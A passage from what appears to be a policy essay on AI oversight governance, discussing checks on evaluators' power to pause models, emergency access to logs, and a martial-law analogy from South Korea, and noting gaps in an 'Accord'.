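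The power to pause a model can also be abused. An evaluator with ties to one company could pause a rival's product out of spite, which would also harm hospitals that rely on it. A pause could therefore expire after a few days unless a second, independent body confirms it. The argument for central control is weakest for appointing overseers and amending rules, because those decisions are rarely urgent and a single controller who made them badly could also prevent anyone from correcting the mistake.

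These arrangements are hardest to maintain in an emergency. After a serious attack, a company might have good reason to lock its systems and send visitors home, including the evaluators who would find out what went wrong. A government might take over a model for national security and keep control after the danger had passed. South Korea's constitution lets a president declare martial law without the Assembly's approval, but requires him to lift it if a majority of the Assembly demands it. When Yoon declared martial law, he sent troops to keep the lawmakers out. An agreement with evaluators would similarly need to let them keep reading the logs during an emergency, and to end the company's extra powers on a fixed date unless someone other than the company renewed them. The Accord does not include these protections.
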